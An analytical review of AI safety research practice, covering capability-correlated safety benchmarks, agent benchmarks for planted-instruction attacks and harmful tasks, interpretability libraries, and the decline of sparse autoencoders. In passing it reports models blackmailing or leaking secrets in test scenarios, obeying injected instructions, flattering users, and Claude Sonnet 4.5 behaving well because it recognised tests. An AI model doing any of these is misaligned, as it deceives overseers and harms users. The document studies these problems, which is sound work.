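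To get a single number for capability, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the scores so that every test had an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 tests on which the models differed most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the models. They ranked the models by this sum and by each safety benchmark, reversing the scores where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They report the correlations as percentages, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to score as less safe.

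| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Accurate answers about long texts, used in research on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
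| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to extract harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are effectively capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. Scores on most of them also rose with the amount of computing used in training, so a company could improve its safety scores by spending more on computing.

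The choice of metric can be enough to cause the trouble. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form it is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is actually right. Imagine a model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model always says 90% and is right 80% of the time. It is overconfident, but it gets 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 and so looks better, because the second term falls as a model becomes more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy in language models. For a measure based on the first term alone, it was 20.1%.

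A high correlation with capability isn't always a fault in the test. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, TruthfulQA should show that. Ren and colleagues accept this, but reply that safety researchers should then leave the problem to the companies, which will solve it anyway by building larger models, and work on whatever gets worse as models grow. That is sound advice about where extra people are useful, if the trend continues. Researchers can also use a correlated benchmark properly by comparing two safety techniques on the same model, which keeps capability fixed. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers keep following such rules once a benchmark becomes popular, and cite research on image recognition, where later papers stopped using measures that adjusted for capability.

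Ren and colleagues' remarks on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check, matter most to the dispute about narrowing. Researchers often test their ideas on QuALITY or on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with a correlation of 77.7%. Ren and colleagues say that as a result, many of the methods have become ways of getting more questions right, and some researchers now use the name "scalable oversight" for work on improving mathematical performance. If they are right, the convenience of a dataset has shifted a safety topic toward ordinary capability research. They give examples but don't count how often this happens.

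Their conclusion goes further than the evidence. They call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" because intuitive arguments were bad at predicting which benchmarks would correlate with capability. That is a good reason to measure the correlation, which anyone can now do in a few days, but it doesn't show that theorists were wrong about which dangers matter. A theorist may be right about the danger of deceitful AI even after misjudging whether a particular benchmark correlates with capability.

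### The 2026 follow-up

The models in *Safetywashing* answered questions. AI companies have since turned to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, and new benchmarks test them. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads a record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks on request.

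R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

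The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was the safest on AgentHarm but nearly the worst on InjecAgent, and it labeled almost every harmless record in R-Judge unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may do well partly through incompetence. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo had even less science knowledge and scored badly on AgentHarm.

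More capable models were not safer on every measure. Among 20 models, a combined score for knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. In a similar group of 21, it correlated at −0.44 with good behaviour in invented scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of these decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The negative figure shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues widened the group to 40 models, and they can't rule out that the difference between the two figures is chance. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety by company, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters, though each company supplied only a few.

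These results make the safetywashing charge harder to apply to agents than to the question-and-answer tests of 2024. They are also fragile. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each benchmark, and their own data show that patterns found in a few models can be unreliable. With seven models, they saw a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge measures, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

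*Position* (2026) argues that machine-learning research should focus on ideas rather than scores, and cites work showing that the winner often depends on the choice of test. Hardt's reassuring results don't contradict this, because the two ImageNet-like datasets test models on the same kind of problem. Tests for blackmail, planted instructions and harmful requests pose different kinds of problem, so when a developer publishes one of these scores as "safety", that choice decides which model looks best.

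### What carries over to safety

Safety researchers have the same incentives as other machine-learning researchers. They need results that reviewers can compare, they reuse famous datasets, and they borrow data that someone collected for another purpose, as the work on QuALITY shows. They can also find many faults the same way other researchers do, without knowing anything about future AI. For example, researchers noticed that a program can beat R-Judge by always answering "unsafe", and Karvonen and colleagues showed that reconstruction was a poor guide to the quality of sparse autoencoders.

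But the strongest defence of benchmarks does not carry over to safety research. Recht and colleagues could collect new photographs because pictures of dogs are plentiful and people agree on which ones show a spaniel. Safety researchers can write new questions of the same kind, which would reveal overfitting to the old ones, but they can't collect examples of the behaviour that matters most, that of systems nobody has built yet. When Wang and colleagues checked AgentHarm against an outside measure, they used another test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The correlation of +0.72, after allowing for knowledge, therefore shows agreement between two tests of much the same thing.

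People also need a different kind of answer from safety tests. A researcher choosing between two image classifiers only has to know which is better, so a test is still good if every model loses 12 points on it but the ranking stays the same. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to know how often it will do something terrible, so a 12-point loss would be alarming even if the ranking held. The terrible behavior may also be rare. The public version of AgentHarm that Wang and colleagues used has 44 basic tasks. If these were a random sample of harmful requests, a model that refused all 44 could still comply with more than 6% of such requests, at 95% confidence.

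The same ability can also count both for and against a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is better than GPT-2 in every descriptive sense but may be worse normatively, since it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 could not. Whether it does depends on who is using it and what safeguards are in place, which a fixed list of questions leaves out.

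Relying on a single favoured score is riskier in safety than it was in image recognition. If ImageNet had been a bad test, people would have found out when the winning programs failed to sort their photographs. Safety researchers have to rely on disagreement between tests for the same warning. The low agreement that Wang and colleagues found is some evidence that the tests measure different things, though it is inconvenient for a company that wants one number. A field that used only AgentHarm would not have learned that the model that scored safest on it obeyed most of the malicious instructions in InjecAgent.

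## How interpretability libraries and evaluation harnesses steer the choice of questions

Benchmarks affect how researchers judge answers, but software can influence them earlier, when they are choosing questions, because it changes how long each question takes. A question that existing tools cover may take hours, while one they don't cover may take weeks. A researcher with a free week will tend to choose the first and leave the second for someone with more time. The main tools' public documentation is detailed enough to show roughly which questions take hours and which take weeks.

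### Tools for looking inside models

TransformerLens is useful only for models it can load, and until this year its developers struggled to keep up with new ones. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), now the library's main maintainer, calls adding models its "single biggest pain point" and blames the old design. Earlier versions contained one general-purpose transformer, and the developers had to rewrite every new kind of model to fit it. An analysis written for one model then worked on all the others, but each addition took a lot of effort, and any departure from the original code could introduce a bug.

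Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, released on 17 April 2026, keeps each model's own code and uses a short adapter to locate the parts that researchers want to examine. It supported 48 kinds of model at release, compared with about two dozen for version 2.0. The migration guide leaves open how the new version should spread a model over several graphics processors, which is inconvenient for anyone studying the largest open models. The maintainers will extend their benchmark suite to models like Mamba only if such models become a priority or a user asks. That is a sensible way to ration their time, but the people most likely to ask are existing users, most of whom presumably came to study transformers.

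A library's defaults can change results as well as save time. Until version 3.0, TransformerLens by default rewrote a model's weights on loading into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. This preserved the model's predictions but changed some of its internal activations. The new version leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the rewriting. Two people who run the same analysis on the same model may therefore record different activations if they use the defaults of different versions.

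SAELens is the usual library for training and loading SAEs. According to its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a user can typically train a decent SAE for a real language model in a matter of hours on a single A100 data-centre GPU. Of the seven designs it covers, the guide labels three "state-of-the-art", three "legacy", and one as meant for research on SAEs themselves. The legacy designs include the original, which penalises the sum of the feature strengths, and TopK, which keeps only the K strongest features on each input. The research group EleutherAI built a rival library around TopK, and its developers said they did not plan to support the original design because they thought TopK better. A newcomer who followed both groups' advice would use neither the original design nor TopK, though each was once a reasonable choice.

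The SAELens guide says that the default settings may not be the best ones for serious work, and suggests starting from the settings of an SAE that has already been published. This is good advice for each user, but it will tend to make everyone's SAEs alike. Researchers can use SAELens with any model written in PyTorch, the framework that most of the field uses, but the guide recommends TransformerLens. They may have to write their own code to load an SAE made with another library.

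Researchers can download SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collections instead of training their own. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set had kept such research mostly inside companies. For the first collection, they used more than a fifth of the computing that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations. For the second, in December 2025, Google stored about five times as much.

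These figures are consistent with one SAE taking hours, because a collection includes SAEs for every layer of several models, often in several sizes. A doctoral student can afford to study one layer of almost any open model. To follow a calculation through all the layers, she needs a full set, so she will probably choose a model for which a company has paid for one. Even these models are covered unevenly. Google trained SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but it trained cross-layer transcoders, networks designed to trace a calculation through the whole model, only for the two smallest.

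The release also changed the relative cost of methods. Google notes that SAEs are expensive to train compared with probes or with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If everyone had to pay to train their own SAEs, more people would presumably start with the cheaper methods. Google has already paid to train SAEs for Gemma models, so users can choose them without considering whether they are worth the money.

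For everything except full circuit tracing, Google also recommends particular SAEs. They come from four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, and have about 64,000 or 256,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at a time. Google published a list of 22 open problems for the collection, and four of its five headings mention SAEs. One problem is whether SAEs can be used to tell if a model is planning deceptively. This is close to the centre of alignment research, but it starts from one method, whereas someone who started from the danger might ask which of several methods would catch a deceptive model.

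### Tools for testing behaviour

Inspect is more open-ended, because its users can write their own tasks as well as choose the model. They can also give the model tools, and other programmers can publish extensions as separate packages. Questions fit Inspect most easily when they consist of many separate items, each with an answer that a program or another model can grade. Inspect would be little help in studying something that happens once, such as how a company reacts when its model misbehaves.

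Many of the ready-made tests for Inspect come from *Inspect Evals*, a shared collection run by Generality Labs, a London non-profit. Generality Labs now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report faults, or write any test they like and list it in a register that points to wherever they keep it, but they have to maintain that test themselves.

Anthropic made new tests even easier to create when it released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A user describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an assistant finding signs of fraud while doing a firm's accounts. One model, the auditor, plays the people and software in that situation while talking to the model under test. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception or flattery. Anthropic supplied 111 descriptions with the first release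 and tried them on 14 models. Researchers can add their own without programming, so Petri supports a wide range of topics. But it can only detect behaviour that shows up in a conversation and that the judge recognises.

### Two questions about a model that gives in

Suppose a researcher wants to understand why chatbots abandon a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. She could ask which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are active when Gemma 3 does this, and whether switching them off prevents it. Or she could ask when in its training a model started doing this, which might matter more to somebody trying to prevent it. To answer that, she needs checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The makers of some open models, such as OLMo, publish them. The times below are rough, unmeasured estimates for a competent newcomer.

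| Step | Which features are active when Gemma 3 gives in? | When did a model start to give in? |
|---|---|---|
| Get the model running | 1 hour, including a ready-made SAE | 2 days, for ten checkpoints |
| Train and check SAEs | None | 5 days, for ten SAEs |
| Write and score 200 test conversations | 4 hours | 2 days, because half-trained models converse badly |
| Find the relevant features | 3 hours | 5 days, to match features across ten SAEs |
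| Switch the features off and test again | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Total | 12 hours | 16 working days |

TransformerLens has an adapter for OLMo and accepts a model the user has loaded, so she wouldn't have to start from nothing. The hardest part is matching features between SAEs, because each SAE orders its features arbitrarily and one may split a concept that another keeps whole. Google lists a similar problem, matching features between the layers of a single model, among its open questions.

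If a working day has eight hours, the second question takes almost eleven times as long as the first, so it would have to be almost eleven times as valuable to be an equally good use of her time. If she has only one week, she can't choose it, however valuable it is. With three months she could, and she would have time left over. Missing support should therefore influence short projects the most, including the work of students and newcomers, who have less reason to expect a second chance.

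Her ten SAEs would make the same question much cheaper for the next person to study, but she would pay for all of them. In Kitcher's model of methods that need a critical mass, nobody gains by going first either. Google could pay for the first question because it had the money and a reason to want people to study Gemma.

The estimates also depend on her choice of method. A probe that detects whether a model knows the right answer takes minutes to train, so she could train one on each checkpoint and might answer a version of the second question in about a week. Someone who learned to use probes first would not find that question so time-consuming, and might not think of it as unsupported.

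### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, made a related argument about her whole field in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea, she argued, can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time were badly suited to the many simple calculations that large networks need. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at such calculations. Neural networks became dominant only after researchers began training them on these chips, with AlexNet's victory in 2012 as the turning point. If Hooker is right, the ideas were held up for more than two decades mainly because the hardware was unsuitable.

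The comparison only partly fits alignment tools. Designing a new chip takes years and a lot of money, so a researcher whose idea doesn't suit current chips can do little about it. Writing an adapter for TransformerLens is a modest programming job, and Larson is building a tool that will have Anthropic's model Claude write a first version. As AI systems get better at programming, many unsupported questions should take less work to study. The first two rows of the table might shrink a lot. AI help would do less for a researcher who lacks computing power or who needs a reliable way of matching features, which nobody has invented.

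Of the tools discussed here, Gemma Scope is the most like Hooker's hardware. Its users can't make their own version, so if it doesn't suit their question, they have to change the question or wait. They can, however, train individual SAEs or use others, such as those EleutherAI trained for the open model Llama 3 8B. A chip also favours one approach for all its users, whereas alignment researchers don't have to use SAEs.

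### What shared tools make possible

The features that draw researchers to the questions a tool supports also make the answers easier to check. If two researchers study Gemma 3 with the same downloaded SAE and get different results, they can rule out SAE training as the cause. SAELens saves the training settings with each SAE, so someone else can repeat the run exactly or change one setting. TransformerLens's developers now compare each adapter's output with the original model's, and few researchers would check code written for a single paper as thoroughly. Without shared tools, researchers might ask more varied questions but have more trouble identifying the wrong answers.

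Shared tools also bring in people who would otherwise have no way to start. Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens with such people in mind, says that many important problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. The browser demo of Gemma Scope 2 directs complete beginners to an easier demo. Newcomers may bring their own questions, as the biologists who gained easier access to engineered mice apparently did.

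Supporters of standard tools can point to the variety of research done with TransformerLens. Its maintainers list work on how a small network learns arithmetic, how a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello represents the board, and how a model completes the descriptions that programmers write inside their code. The maintainers chose these examples, so the list can't show what most users do, but it does show that people can use the library to study different questions. However, none of the eight papers on the list is mainly about dangerous behaviour, and most study small models or toy tasks, which were the easiest to study when the library was new.

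A harness such as Inspect could broaden the topics the field studies while narrowing its methods. Anyone who can write a dataset and a scorer can test for a danger that nobody has tested for before, so the range of topics should grow. At the same time, more of the field's evidence will come as scores on lists of items.

### What the tools' makers and users reveal

Documentation alone can't show whether the tools changed what anyone studied. The nearest thing to direct evidence is Larson's remark that the number of open requests for particular models kept growing before version 3.0. Those users had chosen a model before the library supported it, so the library did not determine their choice. But the critics worry about people who wanted an unsupported model and switched to a supported one without filing a request, and the number of open requests would not include them.

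Usage figures are scarce. Google's page introducing Gemma Scope 2 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, doesn't track downloads. An undated count for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect gives 1,281 stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) and 286 forks (copies that other people made, often to modify the code). These numbers suggest that many programmers were interested, but they don't show how many ran a ready-made test and how many wrote their own, which one would need to know to judge whether Inspect broadens research.

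Researchers could learn more from the release of TransformerLens 3.0, which added support for many kinds of model on a single day. If the lack of support held people back, interpretability papers on the newly supported models should have become more common after April 2026, relative to papers on models that the library already covered. Even a clear increase would mostly be evidence about which models people study, because researchers could ask the same questions about the new models.

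## Sparse autoencoders from 2023 to 2026 as a test case

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest case so far of a favourite method in alignment research becoming popular quickly and then running into trouble. In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind was working mainly on SAEs. By March 2025 the team had made them a lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much into them. The events in between give some support to both Kuhn's defenders and the critics of standard tools.

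### Reasons for committing to one method

Two papers in 2023 set off the surge of interest. The better known is Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published that October. Before settling on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues had tried to train models whose neurons each stood for one thing. They gave this up partly because training can favour neurons that stand for several things, which they illustrate with a tiny model. Its single neuron is either on or off, and its inputs are of four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three answers the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two answers, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron comes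 to stand for both A and B.

Anthropic therefore had an argument against one alternative before it committed to SAEs. It also had thousands of recognisable features, though only from a single-layer model. The paper lists uses for a good decomposition, including monitoring a network for a particular feature and changing the network's behaviour predictably by changing a feature's strength. Simpler methods could already do something like both, so a comparison was possible in principle from the start. No benchmark made that comparison on a large scale until January 2025, 15 months later.

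### The surge of 2024 and the early doubts

In its first progress update, in April 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to train SAEs on larger models and to do more basic research on them. In May, Anthropic reported features from one of its commercial models and briefly released a version that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a later essay by a researcher who defends the method, attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the number of young people he was mentoring. If so, shared enthusiasm as well as shared software drew people to SAEs.

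*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what those people worked on. Its introduction cites 15 follow-up papers that improve SAEs, scale them up, benchmark them or use them to study how models represent things, but only five that test whether SAEs help with a practical task. Three of those five report favourable results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues wanted to show that such tests were rare, so their selection may overstate the imbalance.

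Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had asked for such tests during the surge. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, with a probability for each. When the paper appeared later that month, Casper (2024) judged in *EIS XIII* that it had done the three things he thought likely and none of the seven he thought unlikely. He gave the paper a score of −0.74, which is the number of predictions that came true (3) minus the number he expected given his probabilities (3.74).

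He objected mainly to the kind of evidence Anthropic offered. It had not shown, for example, that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. He called its examples "streetlight demos", meaning that the researchers had looked where it was easy to find something. One reader replied that outsiders could run the comparisons themselves, whereas only a company could find out whether SAEs worked on a very large model. That division of labour is reasonable, but it works only if outsiders run the comparisons.

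Other doubts were theoretical, and some came from people who trained SAEs themselves. Many hopes for SAEs depended on the assumption that a model stores each of its concepts as a separate direction, so that a long enough list of features would describe the whole model. If a model keeps track of four kinds of fruit and three stages of ripeness, seven features describe this completely. A large enough SAE could instead learn 12, one for each combination. The longer list would be a worse description of the model, even though a person reading it would find a feature like "unripe pear" perfectly clear.

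Some early comparisons were encouraging. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Nanda (2024) and a colleague compared one SAE feature for anger with an existing steering vector, and the SAE feature did better. A team that trusted one quick comparison like this in early 2024 would have had more reason to continue working on SAEs.

### Three tests against simple methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford benchmark from January 2025, tested two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model toward it. It used two layers from each of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, so each was supposed to have a matching SAE feature.

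One of the rival methods, difference-in-means, needs only subtraction:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

If texts about bridges average (3, 1) on two neurons and other texts average (1, 1), then the difference w is (2, 0), and only the first neuron matters. A researcher can detect the concept by taking the dot product of a new activation with w, or steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations. Wu and colleagues gave such methods 144 example texts per concept, each costing less than $0.00006.

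For steering, a language model rated every response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it dealt with the user's request and whether it was fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings a, b and c with a harmonic mean:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A model that praises bridges fluently but ignores the question therefore scores zero. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further). Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. The SAEs were "not competitive" at either task.

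A poor score could mean that the SAEs had found the wrong features or that good features had the wrong labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested the second possibility more than a year later. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning that Wu and colleagues had used as a reference. They call this a partial rebuttal. It suggests that the features were better than their AxBench scores implied. But using labelled data gives up the main advantage of SAEs, which was that they didn't need labelled examples, and prompting is still ahead if Wu and colleagues' ordering holds.

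Kantamneni and colleagues, whose study appeared in February 2025, had reasons to want SAEs to succeed. The group included Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, both members of the Gemma Scope team. They used 113 datasets to train probes that predicted facts about texts from a model's activations, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. One set of probes used the activations directly, and the other used the strengths of the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

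A researcher who tries dozens of SAE probes and reports the best one will probably find some that beat other methods by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation scores to pick a method for each dataset, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the results on fresh test data. An SAE probe scored best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

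Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on harder problems, where they had a better chance of helping because a short list of meaningful features might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns in the data. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and reversed up to half the labels. SAEs brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. They did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example by being in another language. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier.

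The third test was the closest to a real safety problem. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team reported on probes that detect whether a user wants the model to help with something harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is wording meant to trick the model into complying, and the jailbreaks in the test set did not appear in the training set. The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

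Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes on several features did well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

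To find out why, they trained a linear probe on each SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the original activations. The table shows how much the probe's score dropped.

| Prompts | Original Gemma Scope SAEs | SAEs trained further on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| Held-out prompts of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| New kinds of prompt | 0.048 | 0.039 |

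A drop of 0.048 from nearly 1 means that the probe ranks about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 before. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed. Further training on chats helped but did not fully fix the problem.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their dataset. One of the features that best separated the harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences, which probably helped the linear probes too, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, but then found that they could get similar results by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

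Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one such result proves little. They could not tell whether the SAE had learned the concept of "harmful intent" badly or whether it was not a simple concept for the model. In hindsight, they were also less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. They changed course because several groups had found the same thing in probing, steering and attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

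A limitation of all three tests is that the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, conditions in which supervised methods such as probes should do well. Many people valued SAEs because they might reveal something that nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues say that they chose their task partly because it was objectively measurable. It is hard to score a method on unexpected discoveries, so the tests that corrected the field's enthusiasm for SAEs were easier to run than the test that mattered most to some of its supporters.

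### Scores that could not tell good from bad

Researchers had also been judging SAEs by automated interpretability scores, which turned out to be less informative than they seemed. They usually score a feature by showing a language model some texts that activate the feature, asking for a description, and checking how well the description predicts the feature's strength on other texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to SAEs trained on networks whose weights were still random. The scores were about as good as for trained networks.

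A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so an SAE trained on it can presumably find features that respond to particular words, and those features are easy to describe. In that case, a high score is not evidence that the SAE has found anything the network learned. The paper's earlier title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title attributes the problem to the scoring instead of the SAEs. The essay that defends SAEs also attributes the result to the scoring, which it predicts will improve as language models write more precise descriptions.

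Smith and colleagues described another flaw in the usual interpretability scores. Most reports averaged the scores of all features equally, so an SAE could score very well if thousands of its features each responded to one rare pair of words, even if a few features that nobody could interpret did most of the reconstruction. They suggested weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

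SAEBench, with its eight metrics, was supposed to improve on single scores like these. Chanin audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. He tested whether each metric gave the same SAE the same score when rerun with different random choices, agreed with the known quality of artificial SAEs, and could tell apart versions of an SAE saved at different stages of training. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings. One scores how cleanly an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier, and the other scores how well researchers can disturb one concept without affecting others. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either to evaluate SAEs.

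The remaining metrics were noisier than people had assumed. Even the best one, a form of probing, did not reliably distinguish variants of the same SAE design. Researchers had published a series of improved designs since 2023, including TopK, Gated and JumpReLU, and some of the differences they reported may have been too small for the benchmark to detect. In Kuhn's terms, a puzzle needs a rule for what counts as a solution. Researchers had a rule for judging which variant was better, but it often gave no reliable answer.

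### How researchers changed course

In their March 2025 announcement, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that they were not giving up on SAEs and that others should continue to work on them. They thought the large investment made sense only if SAEs would transform interpretability. Since this now looked unlikely, they guessed that the field was "somewhat over invested". They advised people who kept working on SAEs to spend less effort on incremental improvements to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They planned to compare versions of a model before and after training, study models with deliberately planted deception, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

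By July 2025, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had stopped hoping that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. His team set out its new position that December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs, and that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide what it wanted. It had been improving reconstruction without knowing how good reconstruction needed to be.

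It proposes choosing a proxy task with an objective result and starting with the simplest method, adding complexity only when that fails. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's usual alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

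In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, who helped bring SAEs into interpretability in 2022, describes the same events in Kuhn's terms. He argues that interpretability inherited its paradigm from the computational study of brains, including the idea that networks spread concepts over many neurons. He sees two "waves" within that paradigm. The first studied single neurons and ended in a crisis over neurons that respond to several things. The second studied SAE features, and he thinks it entered its own crisis in 2025, with the DeepMind post as the final trigger.

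His anomalies include the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and the fact that small SAEs miss features while larger ones split them up. A third, feature absorption, results from the sparsity penalty used in training. Suppose two perpendicular directions of length 1 stand for "starts with S" and for the word "short". When the model reads "short", its activation is the sum of the two. An SAE can represent that sum with both features, whose strengths add up to 2, or with a single combined feature of strength √2, about 1.41. The combined feature has a lower sparsity penalty, so the SAE tends to learn it, and the "starts with S" feature then stays off for "short". A researcher watching a feature for deceit might likewise miss the kinds of deceit that have their own features.

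Sharkey hopes that a third wave will come from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that add up to the original weights. He is recommending his own team's method, and he says that it is not yet robust or able to handle large models. A reader can accept the anomalies he lists without agreeing that parameter decomposition should come next.

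Other researchers thought the retreat had gone too far. The essay on the SAE "bubble" calls it "an overcorrection", although its author says SAEs never helped in his own research. He concedes that SAEs still account for only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations, but points out that researchers can include the unexplained remainder in a circuit as a separate component and test whether it matters. If it doesn't, the SAE has captured what that circuit needs; otherwise, they know not to trust the explanation.

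*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the larger goal of fully understanding networks and cites progress on models trained to have simple circuits. A 2026 reply to the DeepMind team's proposal, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to the new standard. It argues that if interpretability work has to beat simple methods that don't look inside the model, the work that survives will be "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". Critics had earlier made the same complaint about the focus on measurable problems, and the reply applies it to a team that had just admitted to optimizing the wrong measure.

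### What gained ground afterwards

Linear probes and steering vectors gained the most from these results, partly because they take little compute. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda, with steering and probing as its typical tools. Anthropic moved toward transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a step of the model's calculation instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Smith and colleagues doubted that these would be a "gamechanger" either, so moving from SAEs to transcoders counts as diversification only under a broad definition.

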